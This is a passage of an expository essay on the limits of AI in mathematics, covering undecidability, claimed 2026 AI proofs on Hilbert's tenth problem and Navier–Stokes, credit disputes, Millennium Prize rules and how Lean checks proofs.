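It follows that no fixed consistent system of axioms can settle every value. If a system that can follow a machine step by step proved a value for every $n$, a program could search through its proofs and compute the whole function. The proved values would be correct, because a wrong one would lead to a contradiction. If a value were too small, the system could also prove that some machine stops later, and if it were too large, the system could prove that no machine stops at that step. A system that cannot settle $BB(n)$ cannot settle the value for any larger $n$ either, because $BB(n)$ can be worked out from $BB(n+1)$ by running every $n$-state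 machine for $BB(n+1)$ steps.

For most mathematicians, the standard axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added (ZFC). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the first value that these axioms cannot settle somewhere from $BB(6)$ to $BB(215)$. The lower limit comes from the proof of the value of $BB(5)$. The upper limit comes from a 215-state machine that searches all possible ZF proofs and stops if it finds one of $0 = 1$. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom of choice does not change which machines can be proved to run forever.

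Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states, in 2016. By August 2025 the record was 432. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026, and for the last three, people used ChatGPT or Claude to find the machine, formalise the result, or both. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine, dated 21 October, is the smallest known. Aaronson has conjectured that the standard axioms already fail by 20 states. The complete instructions for a 20-state machine have only 40 entries.

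Stronger axioms can settle more values. For example, ZF plus the axiom "ZF is consistent" can prove that Reshetnikov's machine never stops. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, ZFC cannot settle whether a certain 493-state machine stops, even with an added axiom about very large infinite sets.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

Undecidability also occurs in ordinary algebra. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. One can always search for a solution, but it is hard to know when to give up. For example, the smallest solution of $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$ in positive integers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$.

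In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. He built on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They showed that for any program one can write an equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for equations would solve the halting problem. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* gives a formal proof, which translates a matching puzzle into simple machines and eventually into equations. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (Sun, 2026) reports that no algorithm exists even for equations with nine unknowns. BusyBeaverWiki mentions an equation that Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed in 2012, which has a solution only if a close relative of ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution,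 and ZFC cannot prove that it has none.

The same problem for rational numbers, or fractions, stayed open until 2026. Allowing fractions changes the answers, since $2x = 1$ has a rational solution but no integer one. An algorithm for fractions might therefore have existed even though none does for integers. The obvious way to rule it out was to find a polynomial $\Phi$ such that a rational number $q$ is an integer exactly when

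$$\Phi(q, w_1, \dots, w_m) = 0$$

has a solution in rational numbers $w_1, \dots, w_m$. Logicians call this a Diophantine definition of the integers. Anyone who had one could turn a question about integer solutions into a question about rational solutions by adding a copy of this equation for each unknown.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI included a solution among its 722 papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for rational numbers. The proof uses an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding two points to get a third, instead of defining the integers among the fractions. According to Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *Why should $\mathbb{Z}$ be Diophantine in $\mathbb{Q}$?*, the main strategy goes back to Thanases Pheidas, whose work the OpenAI paper does not cite.

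OpenAI's proof also relied on two other new papers from the same release. One, about a "2-converse" theorem, supplies rational points that the construction needs. The other, about a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, helps to limit the size of the numerators and denominators that can occur. Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain that this limit is strong enough, though exponentially weaker than the one that would follow from the abc conjecture, which is about sums of whole numbers. Their own version assumes three conjectures, including abc, in place of the hardest ingredients. This makes the argument much easier to follow, but it then depends on those conjectures being true.

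Other researchers soon removed the dependence on OpenAI's companion papers. Elliot Glazer released an AI-generated proof on 5 November. By 10 November it had six authors and was in its fifteenth version, according to the references in *$\mathbb Z$ is diophantine over $\mathbb Q$ with 26 unknowns* (2026). *A Diophantine definition of $\mathbb{Z}$ in $\mathbb{Q}$* (Bhargava and Burungale, 2026) proved that the integers have a Diophantine definition, which is more than OpenAI had shown. It compares an elliptic curve with a partner curve, an idea from OpenAI's paper, but uses earlier theorems by other mathematicians instead of the companion papers.

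Bhargava and Burungale represent the integer $n$ by the point $nP_0$, which one gets by adding a starting point $P_0$ to itself $n$ times. Adding two such points adds the integers they represent. To multiply integers it is enough to be able to square them, because

$$2mn = (m+n)^2 - m^2 - n^2.$$

Most of the proof is spent finding equations that hold only when one point represents the square of the integer represented by another. Once addition and multiplication are both available, the theorem of 1970 applies. The proof then uses points on the curve to describe very short intervals that each contain an integer. Any fraction that passes the test has a denominator too small for it to lie in such an interval unless it equals that integer.

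They deduce that, for some fixed number of unknowns, no algorithm can decide which equations of degree four have rational solutions. Their definition also disproves a conjecture by Barry Mazur about how rational solutions are distributed among real ones.

Pasten and Vidaux (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, wrote on 19 November that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's own proof. They thought it was safe to assume that the new proof, which Burungale had at first written alone, was complete. The result therefore has solid support even if OpenAI's companion papers contain mistakes. The integer case has a formal proof, but neither Pasten and Vidaux nor Kozachinskiy and colleagues mention one for the rational case.

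### The continuum hypothesis

A program either stops or runs forever, even if some axioms cannot settle which. It is less clear that every statement about infinite sets is either true or false. Georg Cantor discovered in the 1870s that infinite sets come in different sizes. For example, there are more real numbers than whole numbers. His continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's list, is that no set has a size between those two.

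In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC cannot disprove the continuum hypothesis, assuming that ZFC is consistent. Within any universe of sets that satisfies the axioms, he picked out a smaller one containing only sets that can be built in stages by explicit definitions. The axioms and the hypothesis all hold there. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. His method, forcing, adds so many new real numbers to a universe of sets that the hypothesis fails while the axioms still hold. The hypothesis is therefore independent of ZFC.

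Mathematicians have known since 1963 that the accepted axioms can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis. This resolves the hypothesis if a proof of independence counts as a resolution, but Gödel had argued in a 1947 essay, *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?*, that it would not. He held that the hypothesis is either true or false, and that such a proof would only show that the axioms describe sets incompletely. He thought mathematicians should look for new axioms and might accept one because of its useful consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. Hugh Woodin has taken up this search. Around 2001 he argued for axioms that make the hypothesis false, but he later developed another approach that would make it true.

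Joel David Hamkins defended the opposite view in *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2012). He holds that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. Mathematicians know in detail how to pass from one kind to the other, and Hamkins considers this knowledge the answer to the question. He does not expect a new axiom to settle it, because mathematicians have too much experience of universes where such an axiom would be false, and so would not accept it as obviously true.

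Woodin's change of direction shows how hard it is to choose axioms by their consequences. Better theorem-proving would not remove this difficulty, because the two sides already agree on what follows from ZFC. But his change does not prove Hamkins right, since people also change their minds about questions that have definite answers.

Independence can be much more informative for statements about whole numbers. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, there would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation could confirm it. That calculation would amount to a disproof in ZFC, so a proof that the conjecture is independent of ZFC would show that it is true. This argument doesn't work for the continuum hypothesis, because no finite calculation could confirm that an infinite set has an intermediate size.

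Accepting "independent" as an answer does not rescue claim 4, because any trustworthy system for proving independence will miss some independent statements. Suppose a system missed none. Then every statement would have a proof or disproof from ZFC, or a proof in that system that it is independent of ZFC. Searching for all three at once would always succeed, and would reveal whether any given statement follows from the axioms. Church and Turing showed that no procedure can do this.

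### Proofs that are too long

A proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. In March 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a machine that decides whether a statement has a proof of length $n$. Such a machine is possible because there are only finitely many candidates to check. But with 100 symbols there are $100^n$ strings of length $n$, which is already $10^{100}$ for $n = 50$. Gödel asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with $n$ for the best possible machine. If it grew only like $n$ or $n^2$, he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

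This was an early form of the P versus NP problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. For problems in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. The search for a proof of at most $n$ symbols is in NP because a kernel can check a proposed proof quickly. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, so the number of steps in Gödel's question can stay below a fixed power of $n$ if and only if P equals NP. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP.

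Even so, if P and NP are different, that would only rule out an algorithm that finds *every* short proof quickly. An AI system could still find most of the proofs mathematicians want, because it does not have to try strings in order and the theorems people care about may be far from the hardest cases. A proof that P equals NP might not help much in practice either, if the running time grew as an enormous power of $n$.

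Gödel had already found another obstacle in 1936. His speed-up theorem shows that some statements have proofs in two systems, but vastly shorter ones in the stronger system. For any function that a program can compute, however fast it grows, there are theorems whose shortest proofs shrink by more than that function when one moves to the stronger system. Consider a version that uses Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and a sentence $S$ that refers to itself:

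$$S:\ \text{"}S\text{ has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than } 10^{100} \text{ symbols."}$$

If $S$ were false, it would have such a proof. Peano arithmetic could also check that proof and so disprove $S$, which would make the axioms inconsistent. Assuming they are consistent, $S$ is true. Peano arithmetic can prove $S$ by checking every shorter string, but because $S$ is true, the proof needs at least $10^{100}$ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" turns the argument in this paragraph into a short proof of $S$.

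A prover that kept to one set of axioms could therefore miss theorems that a single new axiom would make easy to prove. Gödel had excluded the choice of axioms from his question to von Neumann.

### Limits on people and machines

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that incompleteness is evidence that people can do mathematics that machines cannot, and Roger Penrose later developed the argument. They claimed that for any machine that produces theorems from fixed axioms, a person can see the truth of some statement that the machine cannot prove. But the person can see this only by assuming that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can also prove that *if* the axioms are consistent, then the statement is true. People trust that ZF is consistent, so they believe that Reshetnikov's machine runs forever. Nothing in Gödel's theorem prevents an AI system from relying on the same assumption. Turing based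 his definition of computation on a person calculating, and he noted that a person's memory is necessarily limited.

Claims 1, 2 and 3 could therefore all come true even though claim 4 cannot. Claim 1 concerns proofs that people have already found. Claim 2 concerns a finite list of conjectures, and the halting argument rules out only a procedure that works for infinitely many cases. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, some trivial program prints the right answers, although somebody has to find out what those answers are. A conjecture on the list might be independent without anyone being able to show it, but incompleteness alone gives no reason to expect this of any particular famous problem. Claim 3 compares AI with people, who have no known way around these limits either.

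In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about Diophantine equations that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not think he had proved it.

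## What do mathematicians mean when they say a problem is solved?

Claim 2, that the open problems people care about now will all have answers, depends on what counts as an answer. Henri Poincaré discussed this question in *The Future of Mathematics*, a lecture for the 1908 International Congress of Mathematicians in Rome. His subject was differential equations, which describe how quantities change. Earlier mathematicians had called such an equation solved only when they could write the solution with a finite number of familiar functions, which is rarely possible. An infinite sum that gets ever closer to the solution can serve instead, but some sums approach it too slowly to be useful. Poincaré concluded that there are "only problems more or less solved".

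In 1912 Karl Sundman published an extreme example, an infinite sum that gives the motion of three bodies under their mutual gravity, except in some special cases. An astronomer later estimated that predictions accurate enough to compare with observations would need at least $10^{8{,}000{,}000}$ terms, and astronomers kept calculating orbits by their old methods.

People also mean different things when they call a conjecture solved. They may require some or all of the following:

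1. The statement is fixed, so everyone agrees on what a proof would have to prove.
2. There is an argument that proves or disproves it.
3. Someone other than the author, or a program, has checked the argument.
4. Mathematicians in the field accept the result.
5. They understand why it is true.
6. They can use the ideas in the proof on other problems.

Claim 2 requires a fixed statement and an argument that has been checked enough for us to know it is correct. Someone who agrees that a proof is correct but says the problem isn't *really* solved is usually thinking about understanding or later use.

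### Open problems with published answers

On 17 October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted it. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching the existing literature. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem.

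By the standard of claim 2, mathematicians had solved all ten problems before anyone asked GPT-5 about them, but the person who kept the list did not know. A solution is easy to miss when a paper settles the question in passing, uses different terms for it or never mentions Erdős. Calling a problem "open" therefore means that a search has found no solution, and how much this tells us depends on how many people have searched. Number theorists would almost certainly have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in an old journal, but perhaps only a handful of people had ever looked up some of these ten questions. GPT-5 did useful work in finding the papers, but it proved no new theorem.

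Less than a year later, the same website had the opposite difficulty, because some of its problems may have had correct answers that nobody could yet vouch for. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that by August 2026 it held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted proofs admit that they are not qualified to check them.

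### Proofs too long to check by hand

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians considered the problem solved until Percy Heawood found a mistake in the proof in 1890. Heawood used Kempe's ideas to show that five colours are enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on them to prove the full theorem in 1976.

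Appel and Haken imagined a smallest possible map that needs five colours. They drew up a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map containing it, colour the smaller map with four colours and turn that colouring into one for the original map. The original map would then need only four colours, so no such map exists.

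The computer ran for about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand, so mathematicians disputed whether such a calculation should count as part of a proof. The part meant for human readers was also very hard to follow. In the 1990s four mathematicians tried to read it, gave up and wrote a simpler proof, which still relied on a computer to check 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed any serious doubt about correctness.

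Checking was also in dispute for the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and says that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the usual greengrocer's pile. Thomas Hales announced a proof in August 1998, consisting of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and an editor told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". The *Annals* still published the paper in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to write a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished this complete check in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the original proof, which turned out to be essentially right.

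### The abc conjecture

The argument over the abc conjecture is more basic, because mathematicians disagree about whether a proof exists at all. Take positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with no common factor and $a + b = c$, and let $\mathrm{rad}(abc)$ be the product of the different primes that divide them. For $5 + 27 = 32$ this product is $2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$, which is unusual because it is smaller than $c$. The conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ only finitely many such triples satisfy

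$$c > \mathrm{rad}(abc)^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It took up four papers, about 500 pages in total, and used a theory he had developed largely alone. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, does not follow from what comes before. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory so far that it was no longer the same theory. In 2021 a journal run by his institute published the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision.

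Publication did not change many minds. Kozachinskiy and colleagues still treated abc as a conjecture in their November 2026 work on Hilbert's tenth problem. Such a long stalemate is rare. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes a more typical case from 2011, when Edward Nelson claimed that the usual axioms for whole numbers contradict each other. Other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim. Disputes can end this way because anyone may ask an author to spell out a doubtful step until each part of it is a plain application of the rules of logic. Neither side of the abc dispute has managed to do this to the other's satisfaction. A formal proof of Mochizuki's argument would settle the dispute in his favour.

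### Proofs and understanding

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn published *"Theoretical Mathematics"*, an article about results that people announce without full proofs. Physicists were producing striking mathematical predictions by methods that no mathematician could justify. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed the predictions but wanted authors to label them honestly, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". They also wanted a large share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof. Otherwise, they argued, a famous person's unproved claim could end research on a subject, because others would get little reward for finishing the work.

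One of their examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way they do it. He took the four-colour controversy as evidence. He thought few people had seriously doubted the result, and that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why it was true and the computer's work did not help them.

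Jaffe and Quinn feared that claims without proofs would drive people out of a field, but Thurston had seen this happen after he published correct proofs. Early in his career he proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years people were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away, because they had heard that Thurston was "cleaning it out". He didn't believe he had exhausted it. His papers had given readers the results without teaching them how he thought. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more time into lecture notes and teaching, and many others took up his ideas even though parts of the proof were slow to appear.

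Tao's essay of August 2026 applies Thurston's view to AI. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and asks what goes wrong if people pursue only that goal. Some of the proofs will be wrong, so somebody has to verify them. A program might then produce long, correct proofs that nobody understands, so somebody has to explain them. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, which means working it into their own thinking and research. Finally, the most important results enter textbooks in their natural generality, each with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks this last stage is the slowest and the most valuable. It has also been essential to AI, since language models learned from theories people organised in this way.

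These stages used to go together. People who solved a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, which they then explained to others, who used it elsewhere. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of progress. Tao expects it to stop being one if AI companies aim directly at raising the number.

Tao also sees problems with the writing in AI proofs, which often dwell on trivial steps and rush past the new idea. He expects this to improve, but says that a proof can also be too smooth. When a human author apologises for a clumsy lemma or proves something with unusual care, readers learn where the difficulty is. When he was younger, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

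Understanding a proof also helps mathematicians check it. Klowden and Tao point out that one misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but readers who know the proof's strategy can often repair the mistake. Experienced mathematicians also judge whether an argument "smells" right before checking it line by line. This judgment is less reliable for AI-generated proofs, which can look flawless and still contain absurd errors, though formal proofs partly make up for this.

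Mathematicians can sometimes reuse an idea before anyone has checked the proof it came from, as Bhargava and Burungale apparently did with OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Mathematicians digested that proof quite quickly, perhaps because several experts already knew the general strategy.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes problem is a good test of these distinctions because the same year brought a proof of the official version, a dispute over who deserved credit and a second proof of the version that specialists cared about more. The equations are

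$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here $u$ is the velocity of the fluid at each place and time, $p$ is the pressure, $\nu$ measures friction within the fluid, and $f$ is an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid, with its acceleration on the left and the forces on it on the right. The second says that the fluid cannot be compressed. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ appears because the fluid carries its own motion. This can concentrate the motion in a small region, while friction spreads it out. If friction is ever too weak to limit the concentration, the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup, or a singularity.

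*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, requires a proof of any one of four statements. In all four, the fluid starts with a smooth motion, and an acceptable solution must stay smooth and keep its energy bounded.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What is to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
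| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth start has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | Space that repeats like wallpaper | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force that fades away | For some start and some force, there is no smooth solution for all time |
| D | Space that repeats like wallpaper | Any smooth force that fades over time | The same |

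A and C could both be true, because fluid flow might always stay smooth without an external force and still break down under some carefully designed one. Any breakdown under a smooth force would prove C, including a breakdown with no force, since zero counts as a smooth force. A breakdown with no force would also disprove A, while one that needs a force would leave A open. Fefferman offers four options to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

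Most specialists worked on the case without a force, but Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, included one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 2023 they had produced a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a force too rough to meet the official conditions.

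Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains their strategy with an abstract equation $N(u) = f$, where $N$ stands for the laws of motion. Start with a smooth flow $u_{lo}$ and the smooth force $f_{lo}$ that produces it. Then add a much finer ripple $u_{hi}$, which appears shortly before the intended blowup:

$$N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) = f_{lo} + f_{hi}.$$

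The construction uses a ripple that the fluid would almost produce by itself, so the extra force $f_{hi}$ can be tiny even though the ripple is strong. It repeats this with finer and finer ripples, each closer to the blowup time. If the estimates hold, the flow becomes singular in the limit while the total force stays smooth.

On 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge announced that they had done this for the Euler equations and two simpler models, with extensive help from language models. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next day. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches out, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. The terms in the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the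 remaining force is smooth. This proves both C and D. OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean, but according to research described in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it does not correspond to the written proof.

### The case without a force

Two weeks later, Howlett (2026) asked in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* whether the proof had used a loophole. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, agreed that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". Specialists mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down through its own motion, whereas OpenAI's proof uses a force so contrived that nothing like it could occur in nature.

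Córdoba defended the forced version by arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force. That is a fair reason to include forces in the problem, but it doesn't make this particular force more natural. Fefferman had given Quanta Magazine a reason for studying fluids without walls. When a fluid breaks down inside a container, the wall may be responsible, but without a wall "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". The same reasoning favours removing the force.

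According to Howlett, three mathematicians proved on 17 September that OpenAI's blowup disappears if the force is removed, so nobody could extend the method to the unforced case without a completely new idea. OpenAI's theorem exactly met the official statement, which had been fixed since 2000, but specialists had been using the name "Navier–Stokes problem" for a narrower question.

### The dispute over credit

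OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. By its own account, it gave all four official statements to separate groups of agents. After about 100 agents had found an unforced blowup in the Euler equations, it moved agents over from other problems. The Navier–Stokes proof was ready on 5 September.

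Buckmaster, however, alleges that OpenAI turned to the neglected forced version only after learning what he and Alpöge were doing, Scientific American reports. He had also used OpenAI's tools for the project, and he questioned whether the company's model might have learned from his drafts, though he said that he did not know. OpenAI denied the allegations, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release and that nobody looked up their user data. But it also says that it cannot rule out the possibility, "while unlikely", that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider worry of whether researchers can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

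The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. OpenAI recognises that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first with the forced Euler result, and Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. Whether C is true does not depend on who proved it or how they chose their approach, but the dispute does bear on what the event shows about AI. If the rumour or the drafts pointed the system towards forcing, people supplied some of the judgement about which approach to take.

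### The rules for a Millennium Prize

Few bodies ever have to rule on whether a problem is solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute does, because it has promised a million dollars. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution must meet four conditions:

1. A suitable publication, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, has published it.
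2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description.

The institute judges acceptance by evidence such as articles from independent researchers, conferences and awards. If it decides to look further, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, and then makes its own decision. It has awarded one prize so far, to Grigori Perelman for the Poincaré conjecture, and he turned down the money. He began posting his proof online in 2002 and the award came in 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes. In between, other mathematicians wrote hundreds of pages filling in the details.

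For Navier–Stokes, the waiting period alone rules out a prize before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one, but this may matter less than it seems, because the institute accepts no direct submissions and follows the literature itself. The lack of a journal publication would be a bigger obstacle. Under the rules, the institute must also consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the mathematicians responsible for them in the award. These could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the institute cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing.

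The rules include a provision for loopholes. If a counterexample leaves the original problem standing after a rewording, the institute may give a small award instead of the million dollars. But this provision does not cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, where a resolution in either direction goes through the standard procedure. To deny the forced proof a prize, someone would have to argue that it does not "satisfactorily" answer the official questions, which would be difficult because C is one of them.

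The institute has been cautious in public. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried". Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) followed on 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It acknowledges that the rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but upholds their underlying principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

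This wording is stricter than the rules, which require general acceptance but do not mention understanding. Mathematicians could accept a theorem because several independent programs have checked its formal proof, even if nobody could explain the argument. Read literally, the 2018 rules might allow a prize for that once a suitable journal had published the proof, but the December statement suggests that the institute would want to wait.

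### Three proofs in order of digestion

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. He argued that the answer itself has little practical use, because engineers and weather forecasters already know well what their computer models of fluids can and cannot do. Mathematicians valued the problem for the methods they expected to develop while solving it. On 7 September, in his summary of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, Tao called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for understanding. He wrote the summary after Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him in a half-hour telephone call, and he expected to use AI tools, among other things, to digest the rest. So AI can also help mathematicians understand a solution, at least when someone already knows the main ideas.

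On 20 November, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. All three came with formal proofs in Lean.

The best-understood result was a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's agents had resolved the same question in September, but people could read this proof, which was also written with heavy use of AI.

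Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without a force came next, addressing the question Silvestre had called the most important. Its strategy is clear and follows a route specialists had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales and ever higher speeds. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. The paper was technically readable, but Tao thought it needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

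The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis was the least digested, existing only as an enormous body of Lean code. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, although mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge questions.

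## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

A proof that exists only as millions of lines of code is too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians who believe it rely on the program that checked it. If that program works, they don't need to trust the author or follow the argument. But somebody still has to check that the code proves the right theorem and contains no tricks.

### How Lean checks a proof

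Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what kind of thing it is. The number 7, for example, has type `Nat`, the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to check that an expression has the right type. Ordinary programming languages do a similar check when they report an error for multiplying a number by a word.

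Here is a definition and a short theorem:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem double_isEven (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

- `def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop` introduces a property of a natural number $n$. `Prop` is the type of statements.
- `∃ k, n = 2 * k` is what the property means: there is a natural number $k$ with $n = 2k$.
- `theorem double_isEven (n : Nat)` gives the theorem a name and takes any natural number $n$.
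- `IsEven (n + n)` is the statement, that $n + n$ is even.
- The last line is the proof. To prove that a suitable $k$ exists, one supplies a $k$ and a proof that it works, and the angle brackets hold this pair. Here $k$ is $n$ itself. `Nat.two_mul n` is a library theorem, $2n = n + n$, and `.symm` turns it round to $n + n = 2n$.

If the author had put `n + 1` first in the brackets, the kernel would have needed a proof that $n + n = 2(n + 1)$. The library theorem has a different type, so the kernel would have rejected the term.

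People rarely write long proofs this way. They use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and Lean builds the term from them. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's manual, explains that the kernel checks every term a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. A faulty language model cannot do so either, because the kernel checks its proofs in the same way. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), notes from a lecture at MIT, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

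Proofs may also use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three, in addition to the rules for types:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
- `Quot.sound`: objects that a chosen relation connects become equal when one groups them by that relation, as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock do on a clock face.
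- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any type that has one, without saying which. Together with the other two axioms, this implies that every statement is either true or false.

The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that its proof depends on.

### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers, Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that people should ask four questions before they believe a theorem because "it was checked in Lean". The questions matter most when AI wrote the code.

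| Question | Who or what can answer it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A mathematician who knows both Lean and the subject | Lean gives no warning, so a reader has to notice |
| Does the code compile? | Lean, on a large enough computer | An error message, or no result because memory runs out |
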